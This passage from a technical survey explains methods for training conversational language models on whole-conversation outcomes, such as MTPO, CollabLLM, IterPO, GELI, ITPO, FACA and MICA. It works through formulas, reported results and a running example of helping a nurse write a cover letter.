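Shani and colleagues tested the method on a task they call Education Dialogue, in which one model teaches another a topic such as the periodic table. The student might learn best through discussion while the teacher prefers to lecture, and the teacher doesn't know the student's preference at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations and chose the better of two lessons, following instructions to favor clear teaching and active participation. The trained models were versions of T5, an older language model, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

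The comparisons included a model trained only to imitate the original conversations, RLHF on single replies, and RLHF with a reward for the whole conversation. The strongest version of MTPO blended the current policy with the reference model for self-play. The table shows how often Gemini preferred this version's lessons and how the two kinds of RLHF compared.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
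|---|---|---|
| MTPO beats imitation | 91% | 96% |
| MTPO beats single-reply RLHF | 72% | 93% or 95% |
| MTPO beats whole-conversation RLHF | 71% | 86% |
| Whole-conversation RLHF beats single-reply RLHF | 55% | 82% |

The paper gives two slightly different figures for one of the comparisons. For the smaller model, ordinary RLHF improved only modestly when it used the whole conversation, so most of MTPO's advantage there seems to come from how it uses preferences. For the larger model, whole-conversation feedback made a big difference by itself.

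Another baseline bears more directly on whether to label intermediate turns. The researchers took two candidate replies, continued the conversation from each to the end, and preferred the reply whose conversation turned out better. This addresses their objection that a rater can't judge a reply without seeing what follows. With a smaller model as the judge, whole-conversation RLHF still beat RLHF trained on these preferences 59% of the time, and the strongest version of MTPO beat the same baseline 63% of the time.

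Shani and colleagues suggest two reasons. The labels describe what happens when an earlier version of the assistant continues the conversation, so they become outdated as the assistant changes. They also compare only replies to the same history, so they can't show that a different path would have been better from the start. Collecting new labels would address the first problem, so it isn't a reason to avoid labelling turns. Gemini replaced human raters throughout, so the experiment also can't show how well people would label single turns, or whether anyone would learn more from these teachers.

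In a second task, a model sold cars and tried to get a high price. MTPO averaged 58.6 after learning from a fixed set of preferences, compared with 53.2 for whole-conversation RLHF and 58.4 for ordinary reinforcement learning that used the actual prices. MTPO's lead over RLHF is surprising because the researchers generated the preferences from the prices using the same assumption that RLHF relies on. They suspect that a preference model works better on conversations unlike those it was trained on.

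### Simulating what a reply leads to

CollabLLM, the method that Wu and colleagues developed, estimates the value of a reply by trying out several futures. A simulated user continues the conversation after the reply $n$ times, and the method averages the resulting scores:

$$\hat Q(h_k, y_k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i), \qquad R(\tau) = S(\tau) - \min\big(\lambda\,T(\tau),\,1\big) + I(\tau)$$

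$S$ measures how well the result meets the user's goal. $T$ is the length of the conversation in tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per token, with the total penalty capped at 1. $I$ is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was. In the experiments, $n$ was 3 and the simulation stopped two turns after the reply. The score can exceed 1 here, unlike in the rest of the notation.

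The next table applies this to the nurse's first turn, with invented scores and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the value Wu and colleagues used for documents.

| First reply | Match with the letter she wants | Tokens | Length cost | Interactivity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.60 | 1,500 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| Question | 0.50 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| Question | 0.40 | 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
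| Immediate draft | 0.55 | 1,200 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Immediate draft | 0.25 | 2,800 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Immediate draft | 0.25 | 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The question averages 1.10 and the draft 0.55, so training favours the question. With only one simulation of each reply, chance could have reversed this, since the best future after the draft scores higher than the worst future after the question. The interactivity rating accounts for two thirds of the gap. Without it, the averages would be 0.30 and 0.12.

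Wu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in several ways. The best method overall was online *direct preference optimization*, which generates new replies during training and makes the higher-scoring of two replies more likely. They tested the model with simulated users on three tasks. In the first, the assistant had to help reconstruct an article, and the score was how much the result overlapped with the original. In the second, it had to write programs that passed tests, and in the third, it had to solve difficult mathematics problems.

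| Measure | Untrained | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity, articles | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity, programs | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity, mathematics | 44 | 46 | 60 |

For the version in the table, Wu and colleagues report average gains over the baselines of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity. The gains in task performance are small in absolute terms. With 200 mathematics problems, the difference between 12.5% and 16.5% is eight problems, which could easily be chance. The gains in interactivity are much larger, but interactivity was part of the training reward, and the judge is told to give high marks for asking relevant questions.

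The human study is better evidence that people benefit. Each of the 201 participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, in a conversation of at least eight turns. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher. CollabLLM users took about a tenth less time than people using the untrained model, and 15.6% less than people using the model told to ask questions. Ratings of the interaction fell between turns 6 and 9 with the untrained model but rose with the other two. One participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

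It is less clear that looking ahead caused these gains. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the assistant's side of the initial training conversations, so some of the improvement may have come from imitating it. The experiment that compared shorter and longer time horizons isolated the effect of looking ahead, but only with simulated users. A human study that included a version trained on immediate rewards would settle the question.

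Wu and colleagues also argue that their method measures what a reply causes, while methods that score finished conversations only find correlations. That seems too strong when the assistant generates its own training conversations, because it then picks each reply at random from its current policy, given the history, much as an experimenter assigns treatments at random. Giving every reply equal credit can therefore reveal the same causal effect, but it needs more conversations.

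### Turning the problem back into single replies

Most developers already have tools for training on single replies. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, show how to use these tools to train on the outcome of a whole conversation. Their method, IterPO, was called Iterative PPO in an earlier version. It repeats four steps:

1. Deploy the current assistant and record complete conversations with their outcomes.
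2. Label every reply with the outcome of its conversation.
3. Fit a model $\hat Q(h_k, y_k)$ that predicts this label from the history and the reply.
4. Run ordinary single-reply training with $\hat Q$ as the reward model, then deploy the result.

If we ignore the small discount for delay, all five replies in the nurse's conversation get the label 7, including the one that deleted her paragraph. Equal credit uses the same information, but here the labels from many conversations train the model $\hat Q$, and its predictions are then used to train the assistant. If similar deletions usually lead to lower scores, $\hat Q$ will predict a low score for this one despite the 7, and training will make the deletion less likely.

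The method relies on a classical result. If, for every history, the new policy's replies have at least as high an average $Q$ as the old policy's, where $Q$ assumes that the old policy writes the rest of the conversation, then the new policy is at least as good for the conversation as a whole. If the new policy writes only the first reply and the old policy writes the rest, the expected score is at least as high as when the old policy writes every reply. If the new policy also writes the second reply, the expected score again can't fall, and the same is true for each later reply.

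This requires the true $Q$, and the developer has only an estimate. If the largest error in $\hat Q$ is $\varepsilon$, the training step falls short of the best available policy by at most $\delta$ at every history, and $\gamma$ is the discount per turn, Jiang and colleagues' result for the version they tested becomes

$$V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi} \ge -\frac{2\varepsilon + \delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so the theorem limits how much the score can fall but no longer guarantees an improvement. If scores run from 0 to 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and training is otherwise perfect, an error of 0.05 allows a drop of up to 1, the entire scale. In a conversation of five turns, the limit would be about 0.4.

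The bound also needs $\hat Q$ to be accurate for every reply, including ones the old assistant never gave. This is the coverage problem again, and training could favour whichever unfamiliar replies the model overrates. Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting more diverse data by varying the deployed assistant's tone, length and other characteristics. But these conversations wouldn't directly show the value of the original policy, so the developer would have to correct for the difference. Very long or unpredictable conversations also make accurate estimates harder.

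Jiang and colleagues tested the method on six negotiation tasks. The trained model and its opponent started as the same 7-billion-parameter model. Each of four rounds used 400 new conversations. The table shows the average outcome in new scenarios. Faster agreements score higher.

| Negotiation | Untrained | Trained on single turns | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling second-hand goods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
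| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing on a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Agreeing on a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

IterPO had the best result in every task except camping supplies, where a method that learned from whether the conversation ended in agreement reached 0.54. Looking ahead made almost no difference when the model only had to agree on a price. It helped more when there were several issues to negotiate, where the model learned to give up things worth less to it in return for things worth more.

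These results don't show how well IterPO would work with users' ratings. A language model took the place of real users during the deployment rounds, and each outcome measured the trained model's gain. A deal that was good for the model could be bad for the other side, whereas the nurse's rating is supposed to reflect how much the conversation helped her.

### Cost, noise and simulated users

Each method pays for its information differently.

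| Method | Conversations it needs | Main source of error | Simulated users during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | A group of complete ones for each first message | Whatever else affected the score | Usually needed |
| MTPO | Two complete ones from each starting point | The preference model | Usually needed |
| CollabLLM | Several short continuations of every reply it scores | The simulator and the short horizon | Needed for every estimate |
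| IterPO | One batch of recorded ones per round | The learned values | Not needed |

For a conversation of five turns, equal credit needs 40 simulated turns with groups of eight, the number that Qian and colleagues used. CollabLLM needs up to 60 on top of the conversation, with two candidate replies per turn, three continuations of each reply and two further turns per continuation. The extra turns make the comparison between replies more reliable. If one reply is a point better than another and scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5, the better reply scores higher on average 68% of the time with one continuation of each and 79% with three.

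Stopping after two turns saves money, but it can miss delayed effects. A simulation from the nurse's first turn would end in turn 3, before she has a letter she can send. Wu and colleagues chose two turns as a compromise between cost and results.

*Regressing the Relative Future* needs no critic. According to Zhang and colleagues, it fits future scores directly to how much training has changed the probability of each reply. But Jiang and colleagues point out that it needs a pair of simulated conversations from each history.

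IterPO's main practical attraction is that it doesn't need a simulator, although collecting each new batch from real users takes time. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* explains that recorded conversations can't show how a user would have answered a question the assistant didn't ask. IterPO has to infer this from other conversations, while a simulator can produce an answer, though it may not be realistic.

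Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this matters by changing only the simulator. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO and one score per conversation from two LLM judges. One version was trained in conversations with a language model told to play a user, and another with the same language model after further training on real users' messages. Then 283 people wrote documents with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at every turn.

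People preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, so the training had no detectable effect. They preferred the one trained with the more realistic simulator 58.1% of the time. The first assistant's training scores didn't show this failure. In conversations with the role-playing simulator, its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, almost the same as the other assistant's 88.7. With the realistic simulator, the first assistant scored only 72.9 and the other scored 82.5.

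Increasing the size of the simulator trained on real messages from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate against the untrained assistant from 68% to 75% on WildBench, a test based on real requests. A larger role-playing simulator didn't help significantly. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with role-play, but there was no significant difference in mathematics or programming.

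This result seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing simulator but did improve people's ratings. CollabLLM started with conversations written by GPT-4o, which may explain part of the difference. The way the studies measured success may also explain part of it. Wu and colleagues asked people to rate the document and the interaction, while Suh and colleagues asked them to choose between replies as they arrived. People may choose a full draft over a useful question, even if the question would lead to a better document. The study by Suh and colleagues is therefore a strong test of the simulators, but a less direct test of whether whole-conversation training achieves its purpose.

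Real users can also be easier for an assistant to work with than simulated ones. When Qian and colleagues had people play one of the guessing games with their trained models, the larger model succeeded 78% of the time, up from 56% with GPT-4o as the simulated user. GPT-4o had mostly answered the model's questions with a word or two, while people gave hints. Whether an assistant does better or worse with people than in simulation depends on how the simulator differs from them.

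More recent work keeps the whole-conversation score but adds information about single replies. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a user simulator, freezes it and runs groups of complete conversations between it and the assistant. It then trains the assistant using GRPO with a task reward, and turns the simulator's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on particular replies. These notes guide the training, but the assistant doesn't have access to them during the conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulators to write the user's messages and evaluate every turn from the user's point of view.

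There is some evidence that learning from the user's next message helps. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* compares a method that does this with a matched GRPO baseline on 312 simulated tasks, including travel planning and data analysis. The method raised the share of tasks in which the assistant delivered a result by 5.5 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and by 2.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter model.

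## Dividing the final score among the replies

Training on whole conversations takes a lot of them, because one score says little about any single reply. A developer can instead try to work out how much each reply contributed to the score, then train on those contributions. The most direct way to do this is *return decomposition*, which looks for turn rewards that add up to the outcome score:

$$R(\tau) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_\theta(h_k, y_k)$$

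Here $r_\theta$ is a model that reads the history and the reply and produces a number. The developer adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimise the squared error over many rated conversations:

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathbb E\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_\theta(h_k, y_k)\Big)^2\Big]$$

This is least squares again, but with a neural network in place of a fixed value for each known kind of reply. The network may learn that replies that delete more than the user asked lower the score, even when they are worded differently. It can then serve as the reward model in ordinary single-reply training.

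The nurse's score of 7 could be divided into 2.5 for the question, 1.5 for the draft, −1 for the deletion, 1.5 for the repair and 2.5 for the finished letter, or into 1.4 for each of the five replies. Both add up to 7, so only other conversations can show which division is better.

### GELI: one rating and many facial expressions

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) applied this to people's own final judgements in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*. They used a collection of 1,656 video conversations, which lasted 31 minutes on average. After each conversation, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall. A conversation has about 159 turns between the two speakers, so one rating covers roughly 80 turns by the other speaker.

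Scoring every contribution at each training step would be slow, so the researchers scored a random sample, usually of 32, and scaled up the total. If a speaker made 96 contributions, for example, they would multiply the sample's total by three.

With the ratings alone, this method had a mean squared error of 172.2, compared with 245.5 for always predicting the average rating. The typical error fell from about 15.7 to 13.1 points on a 100-point scale. But the learned rewards barely varied within a conversation. About 77% of the ratings were above 70, so a model can get most totals roughly right by giving every contribution a similar value, and varying the values wouldn't in itself lower the loss.

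Lee and colleagues' method, GELI, adds information about single moments. A classifier looks at the listener's face after each contribution, and the label $c_k$ is 1 if the expression is positive and 0 if it isn't. The model then minimises a weighted mixture of two errors:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{GELI}} = \lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_k r_\theta(h_k,y_k)\Big)^2\Big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(c_k - r_\theta(h_k,y_k)\big)^2\Big]$$

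The model takes only text as input, so it has to learn which words tend to make people smile. It can then score replies when no camera is present.

| Source of the turn rewards | Squared error of the total | Extra reward when the listener looked pleased |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating for every conversation | 245.5 | 0 |
| Final ratings only | 172.2 | 0.007 |
| Facial expressions only | 1,546.2 | 0.256 |
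| Both (GELI) | 176.9 | 0.063 |

GELI predicts the final rating almost as well as the version without faces, and is much better at distinguishing contributions that pleased the listener from ones that didn't. Lee and colleagues also asked people to guess from the text alone whether a contribution would produce a positive feeling. The corresponding difference for their guesses was 0.087, and GELI comes fairly close to that.

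The researchers then used each set of rewards to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Crowdworkers read 300 conversation excerpts with replies from several sources and marked every reply that met a given description.

| Source of the reply | Emotional connection | Would talk to it again | Made sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the recording | 16% | 17% | 85% |
| Llama 2 before this training | 31% | 28% | 80% |
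| Trained on ratings only | 21% | 11% | 69% |
| Trained on faces only | 23% | 26% | 90% |
| Trained with GELI | 40% | 42% | 81% |

Return decomposition alone made the model worse, and in one example the model's reply was mostly "like" and "totally". Adding facial expressions turned the decline into a clear improvement, although Lee and colleagues trained each version only once.

The evaluation doesn't show whether GELI would raise the ratings it learned from. The crowdworkers judged single replies in other people's conversations, and they liked the participants' replies less than Llama 2's. Yet the participants had mostly enjoyed their conversations. "Uh huh. Yeah" looks dull in a transcript but may be just what a speaker wants to hear, so the crowdworkers may have been judging something different from what the participants rated.

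### Letting a language model divide the score

GELI needs someone to decide which signals matter and how to turn them into numbers. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, for this instead. The model receives the transcript and the listener's final rating, with instructions to divide the rating among the other person's contributions. Each contribution can get a positive, negative or zero score, but the scores must add up to the rating. A smaller text-only model learns to predict these scores and then serves as the reward model.

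Another version also describes the listener's behaviour in words, including pitch, gaze, nods, smiles and facial expressions, which can change how the score is divided. When one speaker asked whether the other had finished college, the text-only version gave the question a neutral or slightly positive reward, while the version with behaviour gave it a clearly negative one. The paper suggests that the listener may have shown discomfort.

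The reported squared errors are 25.0 for the text-only version and 24.3 for the one with behaviour, compared with GELI's 176.9, but they are weak evidence that o3-mini found the contributions that mattered. o3-mini knows the rating before it divides it, so it can get a low error just by making the parts add up correctly. According to the paper's formula, however, the errors are those of the smaller model, which doesn't see the rating. That model would then account for about 90% of the variation in how people felt, using only the text. This is doubtful, because the LLM judges that Züfle and colleagues tested on similar conversations did far worse.

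The human evaluations are more informative. On new excerpts from the video conversations, crowdworkers said they would talk again to the original Llama 2 in 16% of cases, to the GELI version in 23%, and to the two new versions in 20% and 21%. The language model did about as well as the hand-designed method and takes less work to set up.

On a collection of emotional-support conversations, the version with behaviour did better on this question (40%) than GELI (31%) or the original model (17%). However, only 77% of its replies made sense, down from 92% before training. The paper also warns that small changes to the prompt can change the rewards considerably. Before training on the rewards, a developer would need to check that rewording the prompt doesn't change much how they are divided among the replies.

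### Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization

Wang and colleagues derive turn rewards without asking a language model for an opinion or observing the user's face. Their method, Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization (ITPO), uses two copies of the assistant. One is a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed. The other is a scoring model $\pi_\phi$, which learns from the outcome scores. ITPO compares how likely each model finds every token of a reply:

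$$r_{k,t} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid h_k, y_{k,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,t} \mid h_k, y_{k,<t})}$$

Here $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of reply $k$, $y_{k,<t}$ is the part of the reply before it, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The number is positive if the scoring model finds the token more likely than the reference model does. Adding up the tokens of a reply gives what we can call its evidence:

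$$e_k = \sum_t r_{k,t}$$

In the document-writing experiments, $\beta$ was 0.005. At that value, a 200-token reply would have evidence of 0.5 if the scoring model gave each token about 1.65 times the probability that the reference model gave it.

The scoring model learns by making the total evidence predict the outcome score. With $E = \sum_k e_k$, it minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal L(\phi) = -\mathbb E\big[R \log \sigma(E) + (1-R)\log(1-\sigma(E))\big],$$

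which is lowest when $\sigma(E)$ equals the expected score. Suppose the nurse had rated her conversation 8 out of 10, so that $R = 0.8$, and the evidence for the five replies is 0.5, 0, −1, 0 and 1. The total is 0.5, which corresponds to a predicted score of 0.62. Because this is too low, training pushes the total up, and it pushes equally on the evidence for all five replies, including the deletion. As with IterPO, only other conversations can show the model that the deletion was bad.

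Wang and colleagues add up the token values because individual values were erratic. Words such as "with" and "please" received high rewards at some points in training and low ones at others, while the ranking of whole replies settled quickly. The total evidence also came to predict the outcome fairly well. Among conversations with the same opening, its rank correlation with the actual score was about 0.5 to 0.75, so it put roughly 75 to 88% of pairs in the right order.

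The scale of the evidence still drifted during training, so the researchers developed a normalised version. It uses a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, and gives each reply its share of the actual score:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{e_k/\eta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{e_j/\eta}}, \qquad r_k = w_k R$$

The temperature $\eta$ controls how unequal the shares are. At very high temperatures, all replies get the same share, and at very low ones, the reply with the most evidence gets nearly all of the score. The researchers give a Bayesian interpretation in which $w_k$ is the probability that turn $k$ was decisive. The table applies the formula to the nurse's conversation at a temperature of 1 and at 0.4, the value used in the experiments.

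| Reply | Evidence | Turn reward, $\eta = 1$ | Turn reward, $\eta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening question | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Draft | 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mistaken deletion | −1 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Repair | 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Finished letter | 1 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The deletion still gets a positive reward, because the softmax never gives a negative share. If training used these numbers directly, it would make the mistake slightly more likely. ITPO avoids this by comparing the reward with those for the same turn in other conversations that began with the same message. One way to do this is called RLOO, for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". For conversation $i$ in a group of $G$, it calculates

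$$A_{i,k} = r_{i,k} - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_{j,k}.$$

Suppose another conversation also scored 0.8, but its third reply removed only the unwanted sentence and had evidence of 0.5. If the other evidence is the same and the temperature is 1, that reply gets 0.16. The deletion in the earlier conversation then has an advantage of 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12, so training makes that deletion less likely.

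This correction can fail when the two conversations' scores are very different, because a bad reply in a good conversation can still get a higher reward than a decent reply in a bad one. If the other conversation scored only 0.2, with equal shares for all five replies, its sensible third reply would get 0.040. The deletion's reward is slightly higher, at 0.044 before rounding.

Fixed shares also have the odd consequence that the same question can get less credit for the same overall score. In the conversation without the mistake, the opening question gets 0.16 instead of 0.20 because the third reply takes a larger share. The overall score would have to rise from 0.8 to about 0.95 for the question to get as much credit as before.

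### What ITPO achieved

Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics tutoring (scored by correct answers), document writing (scored by overlap with a target text) and medical advice (scored by a language model's rating of the diagnosis). The table compares ITPO with other ways of assigning credit, using both RLOO and GRPO's standardised comparison.

| Way of assigning credit | Mathematics, RLOO / GRPO | Documents, RLOO / GRPO | Diagnosis, RLOO / GRPO |
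|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | 29.1 / 26.4 | 37.4 / 39.3 | 65.1 / 66.4 |
| Random shares | 30.0 / 26.6 | 37.8 / 38.5 | 63.2 / 62.0 |
| Shares from an LLM judge | 28.9 / 30.6 | 42.3 / 42.5 | 66.8 / 63.1 |
| ITPO, evidence used directly | 29.1 / 26.4 | 44.6 / 44.6 | 68.4 / 67.6 |
| ITPO, softmax shares | 32.5 / 31.1 | 44.8 / 42.8 | 69.2 / 71.7 |

The softmax version beat equal credit every time. Under RLOO, its mathematics accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 29.1% for equal credit and 30.0% for random shares. Part of its lead over equal credit may therefore be chance or a side effect of splitting the score at all. The evidence for ITPO is stronger in document writing, where it did clearly better than both equal credit and random shares, which scored about the same.

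The LLM judge was less consistent. It beat equal credit in document writing, but in the other two tasks the result depended on the method of comparison. Under GRPO, it came within half a point of softmax ITPO in mathematics. The researchers gave the judge an advantage by showing it the correct solution, but it was a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters. They chose it because calling a stronger model through an outside service during training would have been slow and expensive.

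A stronger judge might well divide the credit better. Three experts chose the best and worst replies in 32 conversations, which gave 64 choices. The softmax version of ITPO agreed with 48 of them and Gemini 3.0 Pro with 58, while random choices would have matched about 16. But the experts judged quality, and a reply can be good without affecting the score much. Wang and colleagues didn't train an assistant on Gemini's division, so we don't know whether that would have produced a better assistant than ITPO did.

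These experiments also don't show how well ITPO can divide a real user's judgement, because a language model played the user and no person rated the conversations. Differences between people's rating habits would add noise to the fit unless the scoring model was also given information about the user.

### Adding the user's next reaction

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* describes Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), a method that learns from the user's next message. FACA gives each reply a number $f$ based on that message. The number is +1 if the user confirms something, finishes the conversation or supplies requested information, 0 if the message is vague, and −1 if the user raises a challenge, asks for clarification or changes their mind.

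FACA compares this number with the reactions at the same turn in other conversations, and adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole conversation:

$$A_{i,k} = A_i + \lambda\,\frac{f_{i,k} - \bar f_k}{s_k}$$

Here $\bar f_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reactions at turn $k$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the main experiments, so that the outcome would count more than the reactions.

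This gives the assistant credit for its opening question because the nurse answered it, even though she never praised it. It also counts her complaint against the deletion. But the penalty may be too small. In the earlier group of four conversations with scores of 7, 6, 5 and 4, every reply in the conversation that scored 7 had an advantage of 1.3. If the nurse complained after turn 3 and the reactions in the other three conversations were positive, FACA would subtract about 0.9. The deletion would still have an advantage of about 0.5, so training would reinforce it, though less than the other replies. In the conversation that scored 6, the same complaint would make the advantage negative.

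The researchers tested FACA on nine sets of simulated customer-service tasks, where the outcome was whether the assistant left the customer's records in the correct state. They trained each version three times. Compared with GRPO on outcomes alone, FACA raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion.

Most of this gain came from two sets of telecom tasks. The larger model's success rate rose from 26% to 84% on one and from 51% to 83% on the other, although the reinforcement learning had used only airline and retail tasks. On the other seven sets, the larger model gained less than half a point on average, and the smaller model gained 2.7 points.

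The difference makes sense because telecom customers have to change settings on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message often shows whether the last instruction worked. An airline customer may not know whether the assistant has entered the wrong date in a database. The nurse is in between, since she can see a missing paragraph immediately but can't tell how a recruiter will react to the draft.

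A test with the smaller model suggests that the reactions themselves matter. Average success was 39.4% with the correct reactions, 34.7% with outcomes alone, 33.9% when the researchers moved each reaction by one turn, and 32.7% when they randomised the reactions. Reactions can also help when all the conversations in a group succeed or all fail, because comparing outcomes then gives every reply an advantage of zero. This happened in 39% of the smaller model's groups.

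FACA's task is easier here than it would be with real users, because it can use the simulator's private label for the intention behind each message. A developer would have to infer the intention from the text, and the automatic labelling that Liu and colleagues tested missed most of the feedback. FACA also counts a change of mind as a bad sign, though it may have nothing to do with the assistant's last reply.

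### Rewards now and later

An immediate reaction can't give a reply credit for benefits that appear only several turns later. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, address this in emotional-support conversations. A simulated user has three kinds of emotional need, and a language model estimates after each reply how far they remain from being met. The turn reward is the reduction in this distance:

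$$r_k = d_{k-1} - d_k$$

These rewards add up exactly to the total improvement over the conversation, but only because a judge assesses the user's state after every reply. MICA also calculates the reward from each turn onwards, giving slightly less weight to later turns:

$$G_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} \gamma^{\,j-k}\, r_j, \qquad \gamma = 0.95$$

Suppose an upset user starts at a distance of 10. The assistant asks what happened, which leaves the distance unchanged, but its next two replies use the answer and reduce the distance to 7 and then 6. The question's immediate reward is 0, while its return $G_1$ is about 3.75. In another conversation, the assistant opens with a comforting phrase that reduces the distance to 9, and its next two replies have no effect. The phrase's immediate reward and return are both 1, so it scores higher than the question on immediate reward but lower on return.

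MICA uses both returns and immediate rewards. It compares each return only with returns at the same turn in other conversations, because returns vary systematically with the turn's position. It compares immediate rewards across all turns in the group, because they show no such trend. The final advantage is the average of the two standardised values. This method avoids generating many alternative replies from the same history, which would take a lot of computation in a conversation of up to 30 turns.

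The table shows scores on EMPA, a test of emotional support in simulated conversations, averaged over three training runs. GRPO used the same turn rewards but added them into one score for the whole conversation. The method in the next column used only the immediate rewards.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Immediate rewards | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
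| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Keeping the turn rewards separate improved every model, and MICA added another 5 to 8 points. Using either of two other language models as the judge during training changed the scores by at most 2.7 points. The gains on EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional understanding, were much smaller. The largest model's score rose from 74.0 to 75.7.

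MICA needs far more feedback than a final judgement provides. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such detailed feedback is hard to get outside a simulation. *EIBench* (2026) similarly uses a simulator that updates the user's emotions after each reply, and training uses the changes as turn rewards. Both methods avoid the hardest part of dividing a real user's score, because a model has already evaluated every turn.

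### Where division fails

Dividing the score is hardest when replies matter only in combination. Suppose a conversation scores 0.8 if the assistant asks a question and uses the answer, 0.3 if it asks and ignores the answer, and 0.5 if it guesses without asking. The value of the question then depends on how often the assistant uses the answer. If it does so half the time, asking scores 0.55 on average, only 0.05 better than guessing. Once it always uses the answer, asking is 0.3 better. A division learned early in training would therefore undervalue the question later, unless the developer kept updating it.

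Dividing the score exactly doesn't solve this problem. In *Turns Matter*, Dong, Tian and colleagues (2026) study assistants that watch a video and decide at each moment whether to comment. They score the conversation as if the assistant had stayed silent after turn $k$, then as if it had stayed silent after turn $k-1$. The reward for turn $k$ is the first score minus the second. These rewards always add up to the full score minus the score for complete silence, even if the scoring rule isn't a sum. But if a question adds nothing to the score until the assistant uses the answer, the later reply gets all the credit. The method therefore trains each turn on its own reward plus all later rewards, so the question also gets credit for the later reply.

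The calculation is also much easier for video than for a chat, because the video continues the same way whether or not the assistant speaks. In the chat, the nurse's next message depends on the reply she has just read, so nobody can tell from the transcript what score she would have given if the assistant had stopped after turn 2.

Some methods divide the score using simple rules. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) separates an assistant's useful searches, redundant searches and final answer, and can reward a useful search even when the answer is wrong. The paper says that its rule is a proxy and doesn't establish what each turn caused. Such a rule would also be hard to write for a cover letter, because it's less obvious in advance which replies are useful.

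A learned division can also depend on the length of the replies. In ITPO, the evidence for a reply is a sum over its tokens, so a 400-token reply has twice the total of a 200-token reply with the same average evidence per token. If the totals are 1 and 0.5, the longer reply's share is 1.6 times the shorter one's at a temperature of 1, and 3.5 times at 0.4. Negative evidence also doubles, so when the average is negative, the longer reply gets the smaller share.

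The number of replies causes a different problem for GELI. If two conversations are both rated 80, but one has 40 replies and the other has 80, the average reply must be worth 2 points in the first and 1 in the second. A model that fits the totals well may therefore learn to recognise long conversations rather than good replies. Fitting the average of the replies' rewards instead of their sum would avoid this.

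Even after the score is divided, a reply's length can affect how much it counts in training. Dong and colleagues point out that if training averages over all tokens, a 200-token answer counts ten times as much as a 20-token question. They average within each turn first, so every turn has equal weight.

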